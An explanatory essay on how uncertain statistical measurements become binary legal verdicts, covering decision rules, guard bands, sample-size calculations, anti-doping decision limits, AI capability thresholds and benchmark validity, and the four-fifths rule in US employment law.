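# Turning graded statistical evaluations into binary legal pass or fail determinations

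## How a measurement becomes a verdict

Many laws, and many of AI companies' own safety policies, require a yes-or-no answer about something that varies by degree. A regulator has to decide whether a medical device is accurate enough to sell, or whether an employer's hiring figures indicate discrimination, and the evidence is usually a number with some uncertainty. Inspectors were making such decisions about shop scales and waste water long before anyone made them about software, and the steps are much the same.

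Suppose a regulation permits hospitals to use a program that reads medical scans only if the program is right at least 90% of the time. The maker tests it on 100 scans, and it classifies 92 correctly. An official must now decide whether it passes or fails. A pass may well be correct, but the regulation concerns the program's accuracy on future patients, and the test measured its accuracy only on those 100 scans.

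The official's determination has four parts. The first is the quantity measured, which is the share of test scans that the program classifies correctly. The second is the cutoff, fixed at 90%. The third is the decision rule, a stated procedure for turning an uncertain measurement and a cutoff into a verdict. The rule might pass any score of 90% or more, or it might require the score to exceed 90% by some margin, so 92 correct out of 100 passes under some defensible rules and fails under others. The fourth is the legal consequence, here permission to use the program in hospitals.

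The quantity measured is often a proxy, meaning that it stands in for the one the law is meant to address. A law may aim to prevent missed and mistaken diagnoses, for example, but before a diagnostic program goes into use, its score on test scans is the closest thing anyone can measure.

The vocabulary for turning measurements into verdicts comes largely from metrology, the science of measurement. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) for regulators and laboratories, divides a conformity test into three steps: measuring the property, comparing the result with the requirement, and deciding what to do. The requirement applies to the true value. If waste water may contain no more than 10 nanograms of dissolved mercury per litre, for example, it conforms when its true mercury content is no higher than that, whatever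 the instrument reads. The inspector has only the reading, so the guide distinguishes the range of permissible true values from the range of permissible readings, and the two need not coincide. The guide describes setting the limits of either range as a matter of "business or policy decisions". An official can use statistics to work out how often a given limit will produce mistakes, but not to decide how many mistakes are tolerable.

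### What follows from crossing the cutoff

The official can make two kinds of error. A false pass accepts something that is truly on the wrong side of the cutoff, and a false fail rejects something that is truly on the right side. OIML calls the probabilities of these errors the consumer's risk and the producer's risk, after the people they usually harm. The size of the harm depends on which of three legal effects the verdict has.

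A gate determines whether something is permitted or refused. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) mentions one example, the American limit on lead in children's products, which is 100 parts per million in any accessible part. Medical device approval is another. When a trial has no comparison group, the device's measured performance has to beat a fixed value called the performance goal. A false pass exposes patients or children to a bad product, while a false fail keeps a good product from them. False fails are harder to notice because the people who would have benefited rarely learn that they missed anything.

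A trigger adds duties and leaves the activity lawful. In another example from Bommasani and colleagues, American banks with at least $250 billion in assets come under heightened scrutiny by the Federal Reserve, and businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties. A mistake at a trigger tends to do less harm, because a firm does some needless paperwork or goes without required paperwork for a while, and the regulator can correct that later. The capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies are mostly triggers. When a model reaches a described level of dangerous ability, the policy calls for stronger safeguards. Mistakes here can do more harm than in the banking example, since a false pass means a dangerous model runs under weak safeguards. If the policy also forbids release until the safeguards are in place, the trigger works as a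 gate until then.

A presumption is a conclusion that stands unless someone rebuts it. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act (AI Act Service Desk) presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic unit of computer arithmetic). A model with such capabilities belongs to a class that carries extra duties. The European Commission can also place a model in that class by its own decision, even if the model is below the threshold.

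The four-fifths rule in American employment law is a looser relative. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal enforcement agencies will "generally" regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the rate for the group selected most often, and will generally not so regard a rate above that. The word "generally" leaves room for argument on both sides of the line. (The rule may not last in its present form. The Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the employment commission's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional, and a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines had reached the White House for review by October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.)

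The harm from a mistaken presumption depends on how hard it is to rebut. A developer with good records and good lawyers may manage this easily, but a rejected job applicant who would need the employer's data to make a case may find it too difficult or expensive. The presumption then settles the matter as firmly as a cutoff that allows no rebuttal.

### True rate and observed rate

In the scan example, the true rate is the share of scans the program would classify correctly if it were tested on every scan of the kind it will be used on. The observed rate is 92%. Sampling error is the part of the difference between the two rates that comes from which scans happened to be in the test. If the scans are a random draw, the typical size of this error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the rate and n is the number of scans. For a rate of 0.92 and 100 scans, that is about 2.7 percentage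 points.

A confidence interval turns this into a range. The 95% interval for 92 out of 100 runs from roughly 85% to 96%, with small differences between methods of calculation. If many testers each drew 100 scans and computed an interval in the same way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. This does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it. OIML uses a related range, the coverage interval, which does state a probability for the true value and so depends on what the tester knew or assumed beforehand. Either interval is awkward for the official because it includes some possible true rates that satisfy the regulation and others that violate it.

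More data narrows the interval, but slowly. With 920 correct out of 1,000, the interval runs from just above 90% to about 93.5%, and with 9,200 out of 10,000, from about 91.5% to 92.5%. Making the interval about ten times narrower takes a hundred times as many scans, so testers often stop before they can settle a borderline case.

The same arithmetic gives the chances of a wrong verdict. The simplest decision rule passes any program that gets at least 90 of 100 scans right. This rule will wrongly pass a program with a true rate of 88% about one time in three, and wrongly fail a program with a true rate of 92% about 18% of the time.

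These figures show how often a bad program will pass, which is easily confused with how often a program that passed is bad. OIML calls the first global consumer's risk and the second specific consumer's risk. Suppose makers submit 100 programs, half with a true rate of 88% and half with 92%. About 58 will pass, and about 17 of those, or 29%, will be false passes. If 90 of the 100 are at 88% and only ten at 92%, about 38 will pass, and nearly four in five of them will be false passes. The test, cutoff and decision rule are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the mix of programs, which an official who sees a single score of 92 usually doesn't know.

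### Error that more data does not shrink

So far the only enemy has been luck. A second kind of error lies between the proxy and the thing it stands for, and the two add up:

observed rate = value the law cares about + proxy error + sampling error

Suppose the test scans all came from one hospital with new equipment, and the program is right on only 88% of the blurrier scans from ordinary clinics. The proxy error is then four points in the program's favour. With 100 test scans, the interval of 85% to 96% happens to include 88%, so the official has some warning. With 10,000 scans from the same hospital, the interval shrinks to between 91.5% and 92.5%. It now excludes the 88% accuracy that patients at ordinary clinics would get, so the larger test makes the official more confident in a false pass.

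According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in the evaluation of language models, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks for AI models) can be reliable, reproducing the same score each time, while systematically missing part of what it is supposed to cover. The survey also cites a finding that 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, that is, on whatever test items were easy to get. The usual confidence interval assumes a random draw, so it may not be valid for those benchmarks.

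Proxy error is manageable when testing for mercury in water. OIML limits its guide to properties with an essentially unique true value and assumes that the tester has already corrected for every recognised systematic effect. Tests of AI models seldom meet either condition. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers and scales because benchmarks indirectly measure abstract concepts that have no definite metric. It takes from Wallach and colleagues (2025) four stages at which proxy error can enter. The first is a background concept, such as good diagnosis, and the second is a systematised concept, an exact definition of good diagnosis. The third is the instrument, here the set of test scans, and the fourth is the measurement, here the 92. A confidence interval accounts only for error at the last stage. Citing a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, *The Benchmark Trap*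 concludes that many are "largely useless" because they lack validity or evidence of it. This conclusion is too strong, since a benchmark that nobody has validated may still be good, but the official has no way to tell whether it is.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) gathered the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Benchmarks that measure the same thing should produce similar rankings, but safety benchmarks assigned the same concept often agreed only weakly. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Those for different concepts, such as knowledge and reasoning, agreed with one another as strongly as those for a single concept did, so they may not measure separate abilities. The study could not identify which benchmarks are faulty, because hardly any have been validated in this way and it could only compare doubtful benchmarks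 with each other. But its results do mean that a model's verdict on "safety" could depend on which of several similarly labelled tests the regulator happened to choose, and a longer version of the same test would not help.

### Why lawmakers draw bright lines

Instead of using numerical cutoffs, legislators could require that a program be "reasonably accurate" and let officials and courts consider all the evidence. Legal theorists call such a requirement a standard, and a requirement such as "at least 90%" a rule. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas an adjudicator decides what a standard requires afterwards, when applying it to what somebody has done.

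Rules typically cost more to create than standards, because somebody has to do the research and settle on 90% in advance. Standards cost more to use, because people must guess what "reasonably accurate" will turn out to mean and an adjudicator must work it out case by case. Since a rule is drafted once but may be applied many times, it is the cheaper choice when many similar cases are expected. Kaplow adds that when people can find out cheaply how a rule applies to their plans, their behaviour is more likely to reflect the law's content. For example, a maker who knows the figure is 90% can keep improving the program until it gets there.

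A rule covers some cases it should leave out and misses others it should cover. Lawyers call these problems overinclusiveness and underinclusiveness, and when the rule uses a proxy, they are the same thing as proxy error. Lawmakers sometimes acknowledge this. Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risks, and the compute figure should change as technology does.

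Bommasani and colleagues likewise concede that most risks vary continuously while thresholds are discrete, and that a threshold centres on what people can measure even where the underlying risk is only partly measurable. Their advice to choose the quantity that matches the law's purpose is sound, but they also describe a problem with timing. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists and observe its effects on the public only after release. Quantities closer to the harm can therefore be measured only later, and a duty to take care during training is of little use if the developer learns of it after release. A threshold that people can check in time to act on it will involve some proxy error.

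The same paper defines a threshold as a "simple decision rule" that compares a quantity of interest with a value and places those who exceed it under more scrutiny. This is not a decision rule in the metrologists' sense, because it makes no provision for a measurement that might be wrong. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from the body that accredits British testing laboratories, notes that many published standards also lack a decision rule and that many do not mention measurement uncertainty at all. UKAS says that if nobody considers uncertainty at any stage, the risk of a wrong decision is undefined and the decision is "worthless".

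The regulation fixes the pass mark at 90% in advance but leaves open what an official should do with a score of 92 out of 100, whose interval runs from 85% to 96%. One official could pass the program and a more cautious one could fail it. This undercuts the case for having a rule, which was supposed to let the maker predict the outcome. The problem may be less serious for a program that scores 99 out of 100.

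## Deciding when the measurement is uncertain

When a program scores 92 out of 100 and the regulation requires 90%, an official can choose among three decision rules. Under the point-estimate rule, the official compares the score with the cutoff and ignores uncertainty. Under the lower-limit rule, the program passes only if the bottom of its confidence interval is above the cutoff, so the maker has to show that the program is good enough. Under the upper-limit rule, the program fails only if the top of the interval is below the cutoff, so the official has to show that it isn't good enough.

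To apply the last two, the official needs an exact method for calculating the interval. The Wilson method, one of those that NIST, the American government's standards institute, describes for proportions, tries out every possible true rate p. It keeps those for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors:

|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 92 out of 100, this leaves the rates from 85.0% to 95.9%. The program passes under the point-estimate rule, because 92% is above the 90% threshold, and under the upper-limit rule, because 95.9% is too. It fails under the lower-limit rule, because 85.0% is below the threshold.

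The rules are easier to compare by the lowest score each accepts. If the true rate is 90%, the standard error with 100 scans is three percentage points, and the margin of error is 1.96 times that, or 5.9 points. The lower-limit rule therefore requires a score of at least 96, the point-estimate rule 90 and the upper-limit rule 85. If a regulator publishes the 90% figure without a decision rule, makers have to guess which of these minimums applies, and the highest and lowest are 11 points apart.

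### Who bears the doubt

A rule's effect on makers and patients depends on how often it passes programs of each true quality. Statisticians show this with an operating characteristic curve, which plots the probability of passing against the true rate. If the test were perfect, the curve would jump from 0% to 100% at the cutoff, but in practice it rises gradually.

Each point on the curve comes from the binomial distribution. If the true error rate is q and a program passes with at most c errors in n scans, then

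P(pass) = the sum, from d = 0 to c, of [n! / (d!(n − d)!)] × q^d × (1 − q)^(n − d)

NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* gives a factory example in which an inspector draws 52 items from a large batch and accepts the batch if no more than three are defective. A batch with 2% defects passes 98% of the time, one with 7% defects passes about half the time, and one with 12% defects still passes 11.5% of the time. The operating characteristic (OC) curve plots this chance of passing against the defect rate. American law uses the curve too, and *7 CFR Part 43*, the federal regulation on sampling plans for farm products, defines it.

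For the diagnostic program and a test of 100 scans, the three rules give these probabilities of passing:

| True rate | Upper-limit rule (85 or more) | Point-estimate rule (90 or more) | Lower-limit rule (96 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 57% | 10% | under 0.1% |
| 88% | 86% | 33% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 96% | 58% | 2% |
| 92% | 99% | 82% | 9% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 99% | 44% |
| 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

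The upper-limit rule puts the risk of a wrong decision on patients, because a program with a true rate of 85%, which is plainly inadequate, passes more often than it fails. The lower-limit rule puts that risk on the maker, and a program with a true rate of 95% fails more often than it passes. The point-estimate rule divides the risk between patients and the maker, which is why OIML also calls it "shared risk". This division may not be fair, because a patient with a missed tumour loses more than a company with a delayed product.

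Testing more scans makes the curve steeper. Under the point-estimate rule, a program at 88% has a 33% chance of passing with 100 scans and about a 3% chance with 1,000. For a program at 92%, the chance rises from 82% to 99%. With 10,000 scans, a program at 89% passes less than one time in a thousand. A program at exactly 90% passes about half the time, however large the test.

Under the lower-limit rule, more data also moves the lowest passing score closer to the cutoff, from 96% with 100 scans to 91.9% with 1,000 and 90.6% with 10,000. A program with a true rate of 92% passes 9% of the time with 100 scans, 58% with 1,000 and almost always with 10,000. A maker with a good program therefore has a reason to pay for a bigger test.

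Under the upper-limit rule, by contrast, a small test helps a maker with a bad program. With only 20 scans, 16 correct answers are enough to pass, and a program with a true rate of 85% will pass 83% of the time. With 1,000 scans, it would pass less than 1% of the time. A regulator who adopts this rule and lets makers choose the size of the test rewards them for running small tests that reveal little about their products.

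The point-estimate rule can also be abused with small tests, and metrologists usually limit the uncertainty before they will use it. In one version that OIML describes, the inspector may ignore uncertainty only if twice the standard uncertainty (the typical size of the measurement error) is no more than a third of the largest error the law permits. If a grocery scale may be wrong by half a gram at one kilogram, the inspector has to measure its error to within about 0.17 grams. The corresponding condition for a diagnostic program would be a minimum number of scans.

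### How large a test has to be

A regulator can set that minimum by working backwards from the curve. Two points are enough to fix it: how often a program right at the cutoff may pass, and how often some better program should. Suppose the regulator will tolerate a 5% chance of passing a program at 90%, and wants an 80% chance of passing one at 92%. (Statisticians call the 80% the power of the test.)

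The lowest passing score then has to lie far enough above 90% that a program at the cutoff seldom reaches it, and far enough below 92% that the better program usually does. Under the normal approximation, "far enough" means 1.645 standard errors for the 5% and 0.842 for the 80%. The gap between the two true rates has to hold both distances:

0.02 = 1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10/n) + 0.842 × √(0.92 × 0.08/n)

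Solving for n gives the formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.92 × 0.08)) / 0.02]²

The numerator is about 0.722. Dividing it by 0.02 gives 36.1, and squaring that gives about 1,300 scans. NIST also mentions a correction for scores coming in whole numbers, which adds 1/0.02, or 50 more scans. The lowest passing score is then about 91.4%. The 5% is one-sided, so it counts only mistakes in the program's favour. The lower end of an ordinary 95% interval corresponds to 2.5%, and a regulator who insists on 2.5% needs about 1,670 scans.

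The number of scans needed depends heavily on how far the program's true performance exceeds the cutoff. With the same tolerances, a program at 95% needs about 180 scans for an 80% chance of passing, but one at 91% needs about 5,400. If a specialist has to establish the right answer for every scan, the maker of the second program may never be able to afford to prove that it complies with the regulation, even though it does. In practice, the lower-limit rule then works like a higher cutoff, and it affects small firms first.

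A regulator can make the opposite mistake by fixing the two error rates and forgetting the gap. *Using OC curves to balance cost and risk*, a guide to planning acceptance tests, warns that ignoring this gap gives a flawed perception of risk. A statement that a test has "95% confidence and 80% power" is incomplete unless it includes the true rate to which the 80% applies.

### Tests that allow no failures

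Some requirements concern rare failures. Suppose the regulation also says that the program must crash on fewer than 1% of scans. If the true crash rate is exactly 1%, the probability of getting through n scans without a crash is 0.99^n. A tester who wants this to be no more than 5% needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.07

and so 299 scans, the figure that Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* also reaches. If all 299 run without a crash, the tester can report with 95% confidence that the crash rate is below 1%. The situation is common enough that the standards body ASTM has a separate document for it, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2009). A handy approximation is that n trials without a failure put the 95% upper limit at about 3/n, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes roughly 3,000.

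The test is simple to run and explain, but it often fails good products. A program that crashes on one scan in a thousand, a tenth of the rate the regulation allows, will still crash at least once in 299 scans about 26% of the time. The tester can allow one crash by raising the number of scans to 473, but has to decide this beforehand. Switching to the longer test only after seeing a crash at scan 250 gives the program a second chance that the 5% does not cover. Repeating a whole test raises the same problem.

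The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred nearly identical scans might all run smoothly for the same reason, and would then provide little more evidence than one scan.

### Pricing the two mistakes

All these calculations took 95% or 5% as given. One way to choose such numbers is to compare the costs of the two mistakes.

Let P be the probability that the program violates the regulation, given everything the official knows. If the official finds a violation, this is a mistake with probability 1 − P. If the official finds none, this is a mistake with probability P. Counting each cost as the harm over and above that of the correct decision, finding a violation has the lower expected cost when

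(1 − P) × C(wrongly finding one) < P × C(missing one)

which rearranges to

P > C(wrongly finding one) / [C(wrongly finding one) + C(missing one)]

When the two mistakes are equally harmful, the right-hand side is one half. This matches the usual civil standard of proof, under which a claimant wins if the claim is more likely true than not. That standard makes sense in a dispute over a debt, because wrongly awarding a dollar hurts the defendant about as much as wrongly refusing one hurts the claimant.

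Criminal law treats a wrongful conviction as much worse than a wrongful acquittal. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the formula gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%. Courts have generally been unwilling to put a number on "beyond reasonable doubt", and Blackstone probably didn't intend his ratio for calculation. But the formula does explain why the criminal standard should be higher, and it implies that anyone who wants to change the standard would have to argue about how much worse one error is than the other.

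For a product regulator, the ratio may be reversed. If approving a bad diagnostic program does nine times as much harm as refusing a good one, the regulator should refuse any program with more than a 10% chance of violating the regulation. A maker who objects that nobody has proved the program defective is then relying on a standard of proof suited to cases where wrongly finding a violation does more harm than missing one.

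Each of the three decision rules also implies how bad it is to miss a violation compared with wrongly finding one. If the official knew little beforehand and the errors are roughly normal, about 2.5% of the probability lies beyond each end of a 95% interval. Under the lower-limit rule, the official therefore finds a violation once its probability exceeds about 2.5%, which is right if missing a violation is 39 times as bad as wrongly finding one. The upper-limit rule reverses that ratio, and the point-estimate rule treats the two errors as equally bad. Somebody who writes "95% confidence" into a regulation out of habit has chosen a 39-to-1 ratio, probably without discussing it. Some of UKAS's worked examples make the choice visible by accepting an item only if the probability of a false acceptance is no higher than a stated maximum.

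The formula takes the costs as inputs, but they fall on different people, and a regulator may have no good way to weigh a delayed product against a missed diagnosis. OIML says that the minimum cost can be calculated directly "given a suitable economic model", but finding such a model takes more work than the calculation. Even a rough ratio of the costs is useful, since a regulator who is unsure whether it is 5 or 20 can still rule out the point-estimate rule.

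### Why a p-value is not the probability of a violation

The official cannot read P off a standard statistical test. The p-value for the diagnostic program is the probability that a program with a true rate of exactly 90% would score 92 or more out of 100, which is about 32%. To calculate it, a statistician assumes a true rate and works out how surprising the score would be. The p-value is not enough for the official, who has the score and wants to know about the true rate.

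The missing ingredient is how common bad programs were to begin with. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that every program has a true rate of either 88% or 92%. A program at 92% scores exactly 92 out of 100 with probability 14.6%, and a program at 88% does so with probability 6.2%. If half of all programs are bad, the probability that this one is bad is

6.2 / (6.2 + 14.6) = 30%

If nine in ten programs are bad, the same calculation with those weights gives a 79% chance that this one is bad. If only one in ten is bad, the chance is just under 5%. The p-value is 32% in every case. An official who considers the two mistakes equally serious should refuse the program in the market where most programs are bad and pass it in the others.

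People who use these tests professionally make this mistake. After explaining the 299 trials correctly, Process Excellence Network adds that 100 trials without a failure leave a 36.8% probability that the failure rate is above 1%. But about 37% is the chance that a system with a failure rate of exactly 1% would complete 100 trials without a failure. The probability that this system's rate is above 1% might be much higher or lower, depending on the kind of system. The same confusion can arise when courts consider significance tests in discrimination cases, because a p-value below 5% sounds like 95% certainty, and the civil standard requires only a little more than 50%.

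Regulators who have records of past submissions should use them to estimate how many of the programs that pass are bad, because patients are exposed to the programs that hospitals actually buy. There are still reasonable arguments for using error rates instead. An official can limit the chance of passing any program at or below the cutoff to 5% without knowing how many bad programs are on the market. For a new kind of product, nobody may know that number, and makers and regulators could argue about it indefinitely. A maker could also object that it is unfair to judge its program by other companies' failures.

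### Guard bands

Metrologists often account for uncertainty by setting the inspector's limit on readings apart from the legal limit on true values. OIML calls the interval between the two a guard band. If the inspector's limit is stricter than the legal one, OIML calls the rule guarded acceptance, which is equivalent to the lower-limit rule. If it is more lenient, the rule is guarded rejection, which corresponds to the upper-limit rule. A stricter limit makes wrongful passes rarer but wrongful failures more common, and a more lenient limit does the opposite.

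The width of the guard band usually depends on the standard uncertainty, u. ISO 14253-1, an international standard for checking manufactured parts, sets a default width of 2u. If measurement errors are normally distributed, a part that measures exactly at the inspector's limit, 2u inside the legal limit, has a 2.3% chance of being outside the legal limit, and parts that measure further inside have a smaller chance. Without a guard band, a part that measures exactly at the legal limit would have a 50% chance of being outside it.

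Speeding fines are OIML's example of guarded rejection. The speed limit is 100 km/h, the police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% of the reading, and the police want to be at least 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket. For a normal distribution, 99.9% corresponds to 3.09 standard uncertainties, so the lowest reading v that justifies a ticket satisfies

v − 100 = 3.09 × 0.02 × v

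which gives about 107 km/h. A driver measured at 104 was probably speeding and gets no ticket. On the cost formula, a standard of 99.9% means that a wrongful ticket is 999 times as bad as a missed one. This seems high for a fine, but one reason for caution is that a ticket can lead to a court appearance.

OIML's guide sets a lower standard of certainty for nandrolone, a steroid that occurs naturally in some animals but that farmers may not use as a growth promoter. The threshold is 2.00 micrograms per litre, and a laboratory treats a sample as suspect only if it is at least 95% sure that the true concentration is higher. The laboratory estimated from ten test samples that its measurements have a standard deviation of 0.20. Because it had so few samples, it must multiply this by 1.83 instead of the normal distribution's 1.645, which gives a guard band of 0.37 and a working limit of 2.37. A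 95% standard is easier to defend here than for a penalty, because a suspect sample only goes on to a confirmation test.

A guard band covers only the uncertainty included in u, so a margin based on sampling error does not protect against proxy error.

### Decision limits in anti-doping

Anti-doping rules require guarded rejection for some substances. For most prohibited substances, any reported quantity in an athlete's sample counts as a violation, with few exceptions. For a small group, which includes some asthma and cold medicines, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets a threshold and a higher decision limit. *The regulation of threshold levels for prohibited substances* (Duffy, Henderson and O'Brien, 2023) traces the term "decision limit" to 2010, when WADA first published a document listing these limits. Laboratories already had to consider measurement uncertainty, but the document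 specified exactly how much to allow.

The formula is

decision limit = threshold + guard band

and the guard band is 1.645 times the largest standard uncertainty that WADA permits a laboratory to have for that substance. The multiplier gives 95% confidence, one-sided, that the true concentration is over the threshold. WADA's *Izšķiršanas robežas apstiprinātā eksogēno sliekšņa vielu daudzuma noteikšanai ar analīzes metodēm* (2020), the Latvian text of the edition that took effect in April 2021, lists the numbers. For the asthma drug salbutamol, the threshold is 1.00 microgram per millilitre of urine and the maximum uncertainty is 10%. The guard band is therefore 0.16, which brings the limit to 1.16, and WADA rounds this up to 1.20. For the stimulant ephedrine, a threshold of 10.0 and a maximum uncertainty of 5% give 10.8, which WADA rounds up to 11.0.

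The rounding makes the standard of proof uneven. The limit for salbutamol is two standard uncertainties above the threshold, which corresponds to nearly 98% confidence. For pseudoephedrine, a common decongestant with a threshold of 150, rounding raises the limit from 162 to 170 and the confidence to above 99%. For formoterol, another asthma drug, the confidence stays close to 95%. All three limits meet WADA's 95% minimum, and the differences favour athletes, but they come from a preference for round numbers and are unrelated to how serious each drug is.

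In one of WADA's worked examples, a laboratory measures ephedrine at 11.208, truncates this to 11.2, and reports an adverse analytical finding because the result exceeds the limit of 11.0. According to Duffy and colleagues, such a finding is usually an anti-doping violation, though one exception is when the athlete has an approved medical exemption. A measurement of 10.9 would have been over the threshold but under the limit. Because of the uncertainty, the laboratory would have reported it as negative, but it would also have advised the authorities to consider the result when planning future tests.

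The laboratory in that example had an uncertainty of 3.6%, below the permitted 5%, but still had to use the limit of 11.0. It could have reported concentrations of about 10.6 or more if the guard band had been based on its own uncertainty. WADA misses some true violations by using the same limit for every laboratory, but a given concentration gets the same verdict everywhere, and athletes can look up the limit in advance. A shared limit therefore restores much of the predictability that a cutoff loses when nobody has specified a decision rule.

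An athlete with a result of 11.2 might argue that, given the laboratory's measurement uncertainty, the true value could be below 11.0. WADA anticipates this argument and says it does not invalidate the finding. The finding depends on whether the true concentration exceeds the threshold of 10.0, and the gap between 10.0 and 11.0 already allows for measurement error. Subtracting the uncertainty again would count it twice. Regulators elsewhere can run into this problem if they build a safety margin into a cutoff and later add a cautious decision rule without checking how the cutoff was set.

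The limit for salbutamol also depends on a proxy. Smith explains in *Froome adverse analytical finding* that the rules allowed athletes to inhale up to 800 micrograms every twelve hours, and that the authorities measure the concentration in urine because nobody can check how much an athlete inhaled. The guard band from 1.00 to 1.20 allows for the laboratory's error in measuring that concentration, but not for how much the concentration varies between people, or within one person from day to day, after the same permitted dose. The cyclist Chris Froome had an adverse salbutamol finding at the 2017 Vuelta, and cycling's governing body closed the case without a sanction just before the 2018 Tour de France.

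## The four-fifths rule in hiring

WADA gives its laboratories a formula connecting a threshold to a guard band, whereas American employers have had only a cutoff and some cautions about using it. The cutoff dates from 1978, when four federal agencies published a shared approach to hiring tests in the EEOC's *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans discrimination in employment. Employers had been unsure whether Title VII let them keep using tests that unintentionally screened out one race far more than another, and different agencies had been giving them different guidelines.

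If an employer hires 60 of 100 men who apply and 45 of 100 women, the selection rates are 60% and 45%, and the impact ratio is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75, which is below four-fifths. The Code of Federal Regulations uses the highest group's rate as the benchmark, so the rule can also indicate adverse impact against men.

If a ratio below 0.80 leads the agencies to find adverse impact, the employer must validate the test by showing, through accepted professional methods, that it is related to the job. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, point out that the agencies don't require validation when there is no adverse impact. Validation is technically complex and expensive, so employers have a strong reason to keep the ratio at or above 0.80.

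Under the Guidelines, the four-fifths rule can be wrong in both directions. A ratio below 0.80 may not amount to adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if a special recruiting drive has made one group's applicants atypical. A ratio above 0.80 may amount to adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. In an example from the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Guidelines, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.75, but the agencies would not infer adverse impact from it. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant and one fewer white applicant, the Black selection rate would have been higher than the white rate.

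These exceptions are sensible, but they are not a decision rule in the metrologists' sense because they don't specify what counts as "small" or what makes a difference practically significant.

### The ratio in a Title VII case

The 1978 cutoff guides the agencies, but courts apply the statute, which makes employers liable for practices with a disparate impact, meaning those that fall more heavily on one group without sufficient justification. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department opinion that attacked the Guidelines in June, sets out the three steps of such a case. The person suing must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person suing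 can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact, although Raghavan and Kim note that very few cases succeed this way.

The impact ratio matters only at the first step, and even a very low ratio does not settle the case. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of firefighter promotion exams because minority candidates had passed at roughly half the white rate. The Supreme Court accepted that this was well below four-fifths and still ruled against the city. The disparity would have been enough to start a lawsuit, but the city would have lost that lawsuit only if the exams were not job-related or if it had refused a better alternative, and it had no strong evidence of either.

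The first step does not depend on the 0.80 line either. According to Raghavan and Kim, the Supreme Court remarked in 1988 that the rule had been no more than a "rule of thumb" for the courts, and federal appeals courts have declined to treat it as the legal test. A ratio below 0.80 can be enough to establish a disparity, but courts have sometimes disregarded such a ratio when the sample was small. They have also found against employers whose ratios were above 0.80.

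Applying the rule also requires choosing whether to measure a single stage of the hiring process or the whole process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion to supervisor, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the original Black candidates and 14% of the white ones, so the whole process favoured Black candidates. The Guidelines generally direct the agencies to look at the whole process, but the Supreme Court held that a good overall result was no defence against claims by candidates whom the test had excluded.

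### When the ratio and the significance test disagree

A significance test measures how surprising the difference between two hiring rates would be if the employer's process treated both groups alike. The usual version, the z-test, divides the difference by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. By convention, a z above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

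Suppose a small employer hires 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women. The rates are 50% and 35%, and the ratio is 0.70, well under the line. The combined rate is 42.5%, which gives a standard error of 15.6 percentage points, so

z = 0.15 / 0.156 = 0.96

A gap at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time. If the employer had hired one more woman, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80 and the employer would have passed.

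A large employer hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,700 of 10,000 women. The ratio is 0.94, comfortably over the line, but the standard error is now only 0.71 points, and

z = 0.03 / 0.0071 = 4.2

Chance would produce a gap like this only about once in 45,000 tries, yet the four-fifths rule clears this employer and flags the other, whose figures could easily be due to chance.

The two tests disagree because they use different cutoffs and treat uncertainty differently. The four-fifths rule compares the point estimate of the ratio with 0.80. The significance test in effect compares the upper limit of the confidence interval with 1.00, so it flags an employer only when the whole interval lies below equality. For the small employer, the 95% interval runs from about 0.33 to 1.47, which is compatible with severe discrimination against women and also with some against men. For the large employer, it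 runs from 0.91 to 0.97. Women there really are less likely to be hired, but the shortfall is almost certainly smaller than the one-fifth the agencies chose as their cutoff.

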